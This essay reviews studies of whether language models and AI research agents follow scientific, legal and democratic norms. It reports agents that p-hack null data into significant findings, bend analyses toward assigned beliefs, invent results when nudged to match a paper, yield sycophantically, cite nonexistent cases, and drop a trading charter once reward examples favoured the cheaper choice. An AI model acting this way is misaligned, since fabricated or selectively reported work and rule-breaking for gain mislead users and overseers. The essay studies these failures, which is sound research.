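Scientists should also give more weight to a good study than to a bad one. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models real web pages with conflicting answers to questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. A page's relevance to the question strongly affected whether a model adopted its answer, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people find important, had little effect.

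Ignoring tone is defensible, because a fraud can write neutrally. Ignoring references is more worrying, although a reference proves little until someone checks it. Neither feature directly measures a study's quality. A better test would give a model two equally relevant abstracts with opposing conclusions, one from a large randomised trial and the other from a small survey, and then swap the conclusions. A model that weighs evidence should change its answer so that it still agrees with the trial.

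Retracted papers should carry no weight. Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini 30 times to assess the quality of each of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The researchers also asked the model whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true, and it gave a positive answer about two-thirds of the time.

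These papers had attracted a lot of public attention, so the model's training text probably included news of many of the retractions. But the researchers didn't put the retraction notices in the prompt, so the model may have failed to connect a paper with its retraction. Some claims in retracted papers are also true for other reasons. Scientists often fail in a similar way, by continuing to cite retracted work.

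### When the data contradict what the model knows

A scientist should be willing to change a conclusion when the data change. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test of this with research agents, models that can run code and analyse data by themselves. Agents based on Claude gave the expected answer to biological questions 95 per cent of the time. But when the experimenters altered the data to support a different answer, the agents often kept the original one. Only 41 per cent of their answers counted as both correct and grounded in the data.

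Hiding the names of the genes made the agents more responsive to reversed data. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but their prior knowledge of the genes overrode it when the names were visible. An ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed this, and neither did the language models that the experimenters used as judges, which kept rewarding the original answers.

Keeping the original answer can be scientifically sound. Suppose earlier research suggests that a gene is 99 times more likely to promote a disease than to protect against it, and a new dataset favours protection by ten to one. The odds still favour promotion by about ten to one, so a careful scientist would keep the old belief, but she would also report that the new data favour protection. An agent that presents its old belief as the result of the new analysis misleads readers about how much evidence there is.

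*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) similarly reports that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of their working records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 per cent. They did very well on tasks that mainly required assembling a workflow, so the difficulty was specific to testing hypotheses. The pattern persisted when the experimenters changed the software around the model, and even when they showed the model nearly complete examples of successful work.

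Scientists can be stubborn too, as Bragg was about X-rays, but their colleagues can refute them, and an agent working alone has no colleagues to do this. Published papers may also provide few examples of people changing their minds, because they usually present the hypothesis that survived and leave out the ones the researchers abandoned. A model's failure to revise its beliefs would then come from how scientists write, even if the scientists had revised their own beliefs properly.

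A stricter procedure can help an agent revise its beliefs in light of evidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that proposed and tested hypotheses but never explicitly stated a belief and updated it based on the results. A protocol then required the agent to give each hypothesis a probability before and after testing. The agent did so, and the evidence moved some hypotheses from likely to unlikely or the reverse. According to the paper, highly rated hypotheses may have survived because the agent judged them well or because it tested them too gently.

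### Finding an effect where there is none

Merton's norm of disinterestedness implies that analysts shouldn't choose a method because it gives the result they want. Statistical tests depend on this. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. If they fix the analysis in advance, they will find a significant result in about 5 per cent of datasets that contain no effect. If they try many analyses and report the best one, a practice called p-hacking, they can find one far more often.

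Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated a 2,000-participant trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and let them explore the data freely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54 per cent of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 per cent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 per cent.

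The individual analyses were sound. When the researchers ran the agents' programs on fresh data with no effect, between 4.1 and 5.9 per cent of the results were significant, close to the expected 5 per cent. The problem was the choice of analysis. The trial had nine outcomes, each measured at 6 and 12 months, so there were 18 obvious tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 per cent. Reaching 98 per cent would take about 76 independent tests, and an agent can approach that number quickly by trying subgroups and different models.

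To measure this selectivity, the researchers reran GPT-6-Luna on random subsamples of the data. It chose its original analysis in about 10 per cent of the subsamples where that analysis looked at least as good as it had at first, but in only 0.3 per cent of the others. The researchers used these rates to correct the p-value:

corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here *a* is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis again when it looks good, and *b* is the rate when it doesn't. With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.003, a reported p-value of 0.01 becomes about 0.25, which is too high to count as evidence. With enough reruns, the correction lowered the rate of false findings from 98 to 5.1 per cent.

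Simulated data might provoke unusual behaviour, so the researchers repeated the test with data from three published economics studies. They shuffled the treatment or invented one, so it could not have had any effect. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant effect 97 per cent of the time.

The request partly explains this. The researchers wanted something compelling and encouraged exploration, though they also told the agents to discuss that the finding was exploratory. Reporting an exploratory result breaks no norm if it is labeled as exploratory, but an uncorrected p-value still makes the result look stronger than it is. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

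In another example, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when its result was significant. It stated the norm but didn't follow it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better on data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, consistently choosing the same analysis even though the researchers asked for the most statistically compelling result.

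Selective analysis is the failure in these tests that most resembles a common fault in published science. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Among those that used statistics, fewer than 2 per cent reported only null findings in their abstracts. A model that learned from such articles would predict that an analysis ends in a significant result.

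The resemblance doesn't establish that agents learned p-hacking from papers, since they could also have learned it from reinforcement learning that rewards impressive results. No human analysts received the same request for comparison. One could test whether the habit comes from papers by telling the agent that it is writing for a journal that accepts studies before the results are known. Such journals publish many null results, so an agent that imitates the literature should search less selectively when writing for one.

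### Analysts with a preferred conclusion

A disinterested analyst resists any belief or instruction that favours one result. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for a bad analysis. The analyst may be unable to find the truth, or may let something other than the evidence decide the result. Experiments that change only the analyst's beliefs or instructions test for the second reason.

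In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs about four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

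Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report the opposite. The gap between the two groups was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. The disagreement shrank but persisted when the experimenters shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

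According to the logs, the two groups of agents got nearly identical results in the first round. They then tried increasingly different models and tended to end by selecting one that suited their beliefs. When an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent got much the same negative estimate, the first accepted it as a finding, while the second attributed it to other differences between countries and added controls. Either response can be reasonable, which makes this bias hard to detect. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields read summaries of 40 of the analyses, and a majority found no major error in 31 of them.

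Agents given a partisan's beliefs analysed data roughly as a partisan researcher does. This is a documented human fault, and the agents' reproduction of it fits the account of a model as a cast of authors. But the gap in statistical significance between the two groups of agents was about nine times as large as the gap between the human groups.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration question and got a different result. They ran Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5, 20 times under each of three instructions. The table shows how many runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy.

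| Instruction | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Told that it holds anti-immigration beliefs | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Told to select the defensible results closest to the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Alizadeh and colleagues found that the stated belief made no clear difference to the conclusions and hardly changed the average estimates. Differences in design could explain why Miao and colleagues found a large effect. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with neutral instructions. Miao and colleagues also examined the single model each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models an agent ran. Averaging hides bias in the choice of which model to report, and part of the bias entered at that step.

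The instruction to select supportive results barely changed Claude Code's estimates either, but it reversed most of the agent's conclusions. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. When it was told to select supportive results, 8 plans did so, and the number of conclusions that quoted such a rule fell from 10 to 2. Claude Code rarely relaxed a rule it had written down. More often it wrote no rule, which left it free to call mixed results supportive. Codex mostly reached the same conclusions as before, so a capable agent can resist such an instruction.

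An agent that selects results on request is obeying its user, as a human assistant might. But the third instruction asked for "analytically defensible approaches", which makes cherry-picking sound like a robustness check. In earlier experiments that Miao and colleagues review, agents substantially inflated their estimates only when explicit prompts bypassed their safeguards. Agents may miss p-hacking when a request sounds respectable, even if they recognise it when a request makes it obvious.

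A similar nudge can lead to fabrication. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes agents that tried to reproduce published results. With neutral instructions, Claude Code and Codex correctly reported when they couldn't complete an analysis. When the experimenters asked them to try alternative approaches and choose the one closest to the original, both agents invented plausible results, filling gaps with numbers from the published paper. Codex's overall accuracy rose from 62.1 to 74.1 per cent under the same nudge, so a score based on matching the published numbers would have favoured the nudged agent.

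Imitation of the literature is a much less plausible explanation for fabrication than for selective reporting. Some scientists invent data, but they hide it, and other scientists condemn the practice whenever they discover it. A more likely cause is that post-training rewards agents for completing tasks.

AI agents can give up an attractive claim when the data don't support it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents worked on open research questions. The agents started with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative findings. Evaluators read the agents' code and the record of their work, and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents behave this way.

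### When a user objects

Under organized skepticism, a scientist must reconsider a claim when somebody offers a reason to doubt it, but she need not drop a correct claim just because somebody keeps insisting it is wrong. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user *sycophancy*.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged the answers that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to suit the user in 58 per cent of cases. About three-quarters of these changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. The models gave up a correct answer in about 15 per cent of all cases. Once a model had begun to go along with the user, it continued to do so 78.5 per cent of the time.

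Models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when the objection included a citation. A scientist would want to read the source first, particularly if it contradicted something well established. The models that changed their answers did so without reading the source. They had no search tool to look it up, but they could have said they couldn't check it and kept their original answers.

Newer models still have related problems. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tested models on mathematical problems whose premises contradict each other, where the right response is to point out the contradiction. GPT-5.2 at its high-effort setting accepted the false premises 36 per cent of the time. No user was arguing with it, so this measures uncritical acceptance of a question rather than retreat under pressure.

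Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations with Claude (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged and gave praise only where it was due. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Many of these conversations were about questions with no correct answer, so the figures are weak evidence of how sycophantic Claude is about scientific claims.

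Published science contains few obvious examples of yielding to someone because they persist, as a language model might with a user. Authors do make changes to satisfy a journal's reviewers, sometimes against their better judgement, but readers seldom see those exchanges. Post-training on human ratings is a more likely source of the behavior, because people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. An experimenter could test this by putting the same objections to a base model, in a transcript of a discussion between two scientists, and to each later version of that model. If the scientist in the base model's continuation kept a correct answer and the finished assistant gave it up, post-training would have weakened a norm that the model had learned from its pretraining text.

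## Tests of legal norms

Courts publish judgments that usually state a rule, the facts, and the steps that lead from them to the result, so a corpus of judgments shows legal rules in use. Because the correct ruling can be unpopular, legal cases can also test whether a model follows norms or popular opinion. Suppose a widow sues a landlord who cheated her, but files a day after the six-year time limit. Most people would want her to win, but unless an exception applies, the court must dismiss her claim. If a model sides with the landlord, that suggests it is following the law rather than common sentiment. The experimenter can then make the landlord the late claimant to check that the model isn't just favouring landlords.

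### One appeal, two defendants

Legal scholars first ran an experiment of this kind on people. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave United States federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The case was real, but the researchers varied whether the documents described the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically, in legally irrelevant ways, and whether the precedent they supplied supported or went against the lower court's decision. Each judge saw one of the four combinations.

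The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges affirmed the lower court's decision, but the rate at which they affirmed it differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy, but not the defendant's personal characteristics.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports the opposite result for students. For *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which decided much as the students had.

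| Who decided the appeal | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Only about 15 judges saw each defendant, so the true effect of sympathy could be much smaller or larger than the measured effect. The finding about precedent has more support. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries on an international criminal appeal and again found no effect of precedent.

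GPT-4o's training text may have included the original study, which had been public for years. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, a 2026 study of how models react to virtuous victims and prestigious witnesses, guarded against this by changing the names, settings and numbers in published test cases so that models would not simply recognise them.

In a second experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2024, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*) asked 61 federal judges to decide a car accident case with links to both Kansas and Nebraska, whose laws differed. Some judges had to follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions and,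 unlike in the war-crimes case, no evidence that sympathy did. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023), their summary of the experiment, adds that judges told to apply the standard tended to decide as if the firm rule applied.

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a test of AI models on a similar problem. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. This is impressive for the firm rule, but the lack of mistakes means less for the standard, because a judge can lawfully weigh a state's connection to an accident differently from the experimenters.

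### Why a model might be stricter than a judge

Posner's explanation is that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, without the motives and pressures behind it. The war-crimes experiment supports this, since the judges' written reasons left out the factor that seems to have influenced them most.

Scientists' habit of publishing mostly successful experiments is visible in their papers, but judges who depart from the law tend not to mention it in their opinions. A model that imitates those opinions could therefore follow the law more strictly than the judges who wrote them.

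Another possible explanation is post-training, which teaches assistants to follow instructions, including an instruction to apply the law. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. The cases set a legal rule against the justice of the particular situation. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide according to justice, while humans balanced the two.

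The models' strictness therefore depended heavily on the instruction. But a model told to decide by justice has permission to set a rule aside, so this result doesn't show that the models would abandon the law under pressure. A better test would give a model the role of a judge who must apply a statute, and then have one party plead for an exception that the statute doesn't allow.

The two research teams' findings differ in some details. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited, describes several attempts to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it explicitly to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Katz and Zamir found that similar prompts made models somewhat less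 rigid, though still far more rigid than people. They also found that supplying precedents had little effect, whereas precedent strongly affected GPT-4o in the war-crimes case. This may be because precedent was the main legal argument in that appeal, while in Katz and Zamir's newer experiments the rule already pointed to an answer.

Models can be much less strict when they play jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) describes a test in which models played jurors with various backgrounds in controversial criminal cases and were given emotional statements from the defendant. The simulated jurors held on to early impressions, and their ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. Some of this was probably acting, since the experimenters had assigned the jurors their profiles. Still, it fits the account of a model as a cast of authors, in which a prompt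 for a judge brings out the formal reasoning of judicial opinions and a prompt for a juror brings out something closer to popular opinion.

### Is strictness the whole norm?

Posner and Saran call the apparent weakness of human judges a strength, because judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quoted this argument in the *ABI Journal* in August 2025. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided nearly the same way as students, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be a worse one.

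The argument about students is weak, because experienced judges may be better at assessing witnesses or running a trial and still be worse at ignoring irrelevant facts about a defendant. The argument about bad outcomes is stronger, but the war-crimes case illustrates it poorly, since the researchers deliberately chose characteristics that the law treats as irrelevant. The judges also gave reasons other than sympathy for their decisions. If a judge writes that a rule would cause an injustice, the losing side can challenge that reasoning on appeal, but it can't challenge sympathy that the judge never states, which defeats the purpose of requiring reasons.

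Norton describes a more defensible way to handle a rule that leads to a bad result. If the law compels her to create a bad precedent, she says, "I will hold my nose and do it." She might add a footnote explaining that a higher court's ruling, for example on cancelling student loans, leaves her no choice, and urge that court to reconsider. When told to follow the law, Katz and Zamir's models did so, but they mostly left justice out of their reasoning as well as their decisions.

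The law itself sometimes calls for judgement. A court deciding whether a driver took reasonable care has to weigh the circumstances, and Norton notes that bankruptcy judges have a limited power to "do equity". In these cases, a model that ignores fairness has misapplied the law. A model can also give a precedent too much weight. Spamann and Klöhn described the precedent in the war-crimes case as weak, and a court may have good reasons not to follow a weak precedent, so GPT-4o's strong response to it isn't clearly correct.

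Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, points out that many legal questions have more than one acceptable answer. On such questions, models may agree with one another far more than lawyers do. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination, all with the official grading rules and a model answer. On the contested answers, two examiners read the rules one way and the third read them differently. Twenty-two models scored in or near the range of the two who agreed, three fell between the two ranges, and one came close to the third examiner's range without consistently reaching it.

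If each of the 26 models independently had a one-in-three chance of adopting the minority reading, the probability that none would adopt it is about 1 in 38,000. The models may have shared a bias towards the more common reading, or the two examiners may have been right. Fifteen answers are too few to tell. But a minority reading can matter in law, since a later court may adopt the reasoning of an earlier dissent, and a panel of such models might never produce a dissent.

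Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions varied much less than people's, which serves the norm of treating like cases alike. But if every court used the same model, a misreading of the law would affect every case in the same way. An article in Lawfare rejects the broader hope that AI could interpret the United States Constitution objectively, arguing that it rests on a misunderstanding of both the technology and constitutional interpretation.

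### A precedent that a court has overruled

A court *overrules* a precedent when it declares that the earlier ruling is no longer good law. This separates a rule's legal authority from how often it appears in text, even more sharply than a retraction does for scientific evidence. Suppose a state's supreme court ruled in 1990 that landlords need not repair heating unless the lease says so, and 3,000 documents repeat the rule. In 2025 the same court overrules the decision, and 40 documents report this. A tenant with a broken boiler can now rely on the new rule, even though 75 times as many documents give the old one.

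When a state supreme court overrules a precedent, it changes the law, whereas a journal that retracts a drug trial doesn't change whether the drug works. The state's trial judges must follow the new decision even if it rests on no new evidence and the old one was better reasoned. A model that compared the two decisions only on their arguments could therefore give the wrong legal answer.

*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tests whether models can recognise when a court has overruled a precedent. The experimenters gave models the full text of a case that explicitly overruled one or more earlier cases, and three tasks that required them to identify which case overruled which. This is harder than searching for the word "overruled", because the court's reasoning may extend over many pages.

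Asking a model to identify an overruled case tests comprehension, which the model needs before it can follow the norm. But a model could identify the case and still rely on it when drafting advice for a client. To test for that, an experimenter could invent a state, give the model a precedent from the state's supreme court, and ask it to decide a case as a trial judge there. Each version of the prompt would add a different document that rejects the precedent.

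| Document added to the prompt | What a trial judge in that state should do | What a model that follows the latest document would do |
|---|---|---|
| The state's supreme court overrules the precedent | Apply the new rule | Apply the new rule |
| Another state's supreme court rejects the same rule | Keep applying the precedent | Drop the precedent |
| A dissenting judge calls for the court to overrule it | Keep applying the precedent | Drop the precedent |
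| A newspaper calls the precedent outrageous | Keep applying the precedent | Drop the precedent |

The last three rows test whether a model has learned which institutions can change the law. As with retractions, famous cases would make poor test material.

Outside such tests, a model also needs information about the change. Stanford Law School's *All rise for JudgeGPT* points out that precedent keeps changing with new rulings. A model without access to a current database can only apply the law as it stood when its training text ended. A historical model with case law in its corpus, such as talkie-1930, would be an extreme case.

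When a court wants the ordinary meaning of a word, the way most people use it is relevant evidence, so a model that reflected common usage could in principle help. An American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case. Daniel Ho of Stanford objects that a chatbot is not a "lookup engine" for American English, because its developers have tuned it to give a certain kind of answer. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, also reject a model's answers as objective evidence of what a legal text means.

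### Citations to cases that don't exist

Lawyers have repeatedly filed documents that cite cases a model invented. By May 2025, a database cited by Norton and Rapoport listed 120 court cases involving AI hallucinations, and Posner said in April 2026 that courts were receiving such filings increasingly often. Neither statement gives an error rate, which would require the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, including those they checked and corrected. The number of known cases can rise because models invent more citations, more lawyers use models, or opponents get better at spotting invented citations.

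Neither simple hypothesis explains invented citations well. No common opinion supports the existence of a case that nobody has ever mentioned, and the model isn't copying a common habit of judges, who normally cite cases that readers can find. More likely, the model has learned the form of a citation without learning to check that the case exists, which was also Galactica's problem with scientific papers. Mik goes further, saying that models' knowledge of law is limited to memorised strings of words. The judge experiments are evidence against that as a general claim, because GPT-4o's decisions responded to a precedent in its documents. But an assistant that applies a supplied rule well can still invent a source when it hasn't been given one.

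Existing procedures catch some of these errors. In 2025 a three-judge panel of the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated an order that apparently relied on invented cases, a problem the trial judge had missed. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes the trial judge's order as apparently the first known ruling in which a judge sided with a party who seemed to rely on such citations. A language model's invented citations get no similar review unless the developer or user provides it.

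### Law as a source of values for AI

Nay (2023) argues in *Law Informs Code* that developers should use law to teach AI systems what people want. Nobody can write down the right action for every situation an AI system may face. Lawyers have the same problem with contracts, which can't cover every event, and with statutes, which have to apply to cases that legislators never imagined. One of their solutions is a general standard that courts clarify as they apply it. For example, fiduciaries such as trustees must act in another person's interest. A rule forbidding a trustee to buy the trust's house wouldn't forbid him to sell it cheaply to his brother, but a duty of loyalty would.

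Nay also argues that law is a more legitimate guide for AI systems than surveys, people's labels of situations as ethical or unethical, or developers' own beliefs. Legislatures and courts have an authoritative way of combining many people's preferences, which these alternatives lack, and courts can settle disputes about what the law requires. If powerful AI systems learned from law, citizens would also have another reason to help improve it.

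A related proposal is for AI to obey the law. Nay quotes Cullen O'Keefe's definition of "law-following AI", a system designed to comply rigorously with a defined set of human rules, interpreting them as lawyers would. A system could satisfy one proposal without satisfying the other. It might learn loyalty and fairness from case law and still break a routine licensing rule, or it might obey every statute only to avoid penalties, like Holmes's bad man.

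Law can also preserve injustice. Statutes and judgments once enforced racial segregation, and their text remains in libraries and databases after the law has changed. Nay accepts that law partly reflects historical political power, but thinks that, "if properly parsed", it is still the most legitimate source available. Meeting that condition would be hard, because developers would have to mark which laws legislatures have repealed and which precedents courts have overruled, and even current law can be unjust. A model trained on unmarked legal text would learn the views of past majorities along with current ones.

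Law also varies by place. The accident case depended on a difference between Kansas and Nebraska law, and the correct answer depended partly on which state the judge sat in. Laws differ much more between countries, and courts in some places punish speech that courts elsewhere protect. A law-following system therefore needs a way to determine which jurisdiction's law governs each action, and someone has to decide what it should do when two countries give it conflicting orders.

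Much of law's authority also comes from carrying out procedures, which a text can only describe. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* argues that replacing a judge with an AI system can change the legal system even if every decision and justification stays the same, because a legal process produces more than decisions and justifications. A hearing, for instance, gives both sides a chance to answer the evidence and may persuade them to settle. Posner notes that judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure. AI may spread first in arbitration, where he says the American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI-driven platform. But an arbitrator's power over a dispute normally comes from the parties' agreement to accept the result, and a model can't acquire that power by training on arbitration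 awards.

### Obeying the law when breaking it pays

The judge experiments test obedience under fairly easy conditions, because a model gains nothing whichever side wins the appeal. An agent working towards a goal may find that an illegal action achieves it faster, and knowing the law well could even help the agent avoid detection.

Suppose a company uses an agent to collect debts, and the law forbids calls after 9 p.m. Each late call brings in an extra $40 on average. The fine is $500, but regulators detect only one late call in a hundred, so the expected fine is $5. An agent that treats the fine as a price will make the calls. If regulators detected one call in five, the expected fine would be $100 and the same agent would stop. An agent that holds to the law wouldn't make late calls in either case.

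Changing the chance of detection would therefore show whether the agent obeys only when it expects a penalty. The experimenter should also run the task in an invented state that allows late calls. An agent that refuses them there too may just be cautious, or may share the common view that such calls are rude. Finally, asking separately whether the calls are legal would show whether an agent that makes them knows it is breaking the law.

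In the trading-charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, a few practice examples that rewarded the cheaper choice were enough to make the model mostly stop following the charter, although it could still recite the clauses. Developers could cause the same problem by accident in reinforcement learning if the program that rewards an agent for completing a task doesn't check whether the agent broke a law along the way.

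## Tests of democratic norms

A model can speak well of democracy, know how elections work, or act in ways that respect democratic norms, and none of these guarantees the others. Support for democracy is a common opinion in English-language text, so expressing it is weak evidence that a model has absorbed anything more. How a model acts is more informative, for example whether it states an opponent's case in terms the opponent would accept, or declines to help an official stay in power after losing an election.

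Knowledge of procedure matters too, because voters now ask chatbots about it. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the research organisation ISD, describes a test of six leading models on American elections. ISD asked 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, plus five per state about disputed claims or past controversies, and compared answers in English and Spanish. A model that gives the wrong registration deadline could stop somebody from voting, but the mistake may only mean that the state moved the deadline after the model's training text ended.

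### Banning a peaceful party

Suppose the parliament of an invented country is debating whether to bar a small, peaceful and law-abiding party from the next election. A poll finds that 70 per cent of citizens want the ban, and a user asks a model whether parliament should pass it. In a democracy the majority normally gets its way, which favours the ban. But the norm of tolerating opposition counts against it, because if a majority could exclude its peaceful rivals, voters might be unable to replace the government later.

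| What the prompt says | A model that repeats majority opinion | A model that has absorbed democratic norms |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent want to ban the party | Supports the ban | Opposes the ban |
| 90 per cent want to ban the party | Supports the ban more firmly | Still opposes it |
| 20 per cent want to ban the party, which has an armed wing | Opposes the ban | Considers a ban, if a court hears the party first |
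| 70 per cent want a lower speed limit | Supports the lower limit | Accepts that the majority may decide |

The speed limit matters because a model that always sided with the minority would also pass the first two rows.

A model might oppose banning a party from an election, even when told that a poll favours the ban, simply because it repeats the most common view in its training text, where many documents praise free elections. An experimenter could detect this by giving the party several programmes, including one that most writers detest. A model that has absorbed the democratic norm would defend the party's right to stand in every case.

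### Questionnaires, leaders and role models

Most research so far has measured attitudes. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in English and Mandarin in three ways. The first test used the F-scale, a questionnaire that psychologists designed in 1950 to detect authoritarian attitudes in people. The models rated their agreement with its 30 statements, such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished", from 1 to 6.

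In English, all eight models averaged below the midpoint of 3.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest, at 1.89. All eight scored higher in Mandarin, though the difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama 4 Maverick scored 3.86 in Mandarin, about the same as the average for people in the 1950s, although the paper elsewhere describes the model's scores as typically 2.7 to 2.9 in both languages.

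The F-scale can show how a model responds to statements about discipline, honour and strong leaders. It is a much weaker test of attitudes to elections, because someone may believe that children should learn obedience above all else and still accept the result whenever their party loses.

For the second measure, the researchers asked the models about the leaders of 197 countries, using 39 questions from opinion surveys, such as whether the leader can get things done. They converted the answers to a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable). The table gives the average over the eight models.

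| Leaders of | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian countries | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Democracies | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Models rated both democratic and authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin, but the authoritarian leaders gained more, so the gap narrowed from 0.17 to 0.11. It did not narrow for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 3 Beta. Claude and Grok refused so many questions that their ratings are less reliable. State media's influence on the Chinese training text could explain the narrower gap, although Piedrahita and colleagues also mention translation as a possible cause.

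These ratings measure opinions about people, which can differ from support for democratic norms. Someone committed to democracy could agree that a dictator is effective, and a model could rate an elected president highly while helping him silence a newspaper.

Finally, the researchers asked for a role model from each of 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. In English, 38 per cent of the names were political figures, and another model classified 35.9 per cent of those as authoritarian. In Mandarin the figures were 45.3 and 42 per cent. The names included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad.

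The models may have taken "role model" to mean a famous national figure. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2 per cent of the political figures they named were authoritarian, and some of these countries have had few other prominent leaders. When the researchers defined a role model as someone who benefits society, the models named fewer authoritarian figures but still named some. The answers therefore mainly show whom a model associates with a country, though they also show some failure to account for whether that person deserves imitation.

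### Do questionnaires predict what models write?

Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, compared questionnaires with more realistic tasks. They gave 17 models statements from 15 questionnaires on authoritarianism, first with fixed answer options and then with free responses. They also wrote 120 scenarios in which the model had to choose an action, and took 1,000 ordinary writing requests, such as one for a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics, from an existing collection.

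All the models agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements, but they endorsed authoritarian views in only about 1 to 8 per cent of the ordinary writing tasks. Across 14 models, there was almost no correlation (0.01) between results on the fixed-answer questionnaires and the writing tasks, though with so few models the true correlation could lie anywhere between −0.47 and 0.61. Free answers predicted the writing better, with a correlation of 0.65, but this estimate is also imprecise. Piedrahita and colleagues used fixed answers for the F-scale, so their scores may not predict much about what the same models would write for a user.

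Einwiller and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 at four stages of training. The base model already endorsed authoritarian views in few of its realistic answers, so OLMo 3's low rate does not seem to originate in post-training, although post-training lowered it further. On the fixed-answer questionnaires, however, every post-trained version scored as more authoritarian than the base model.

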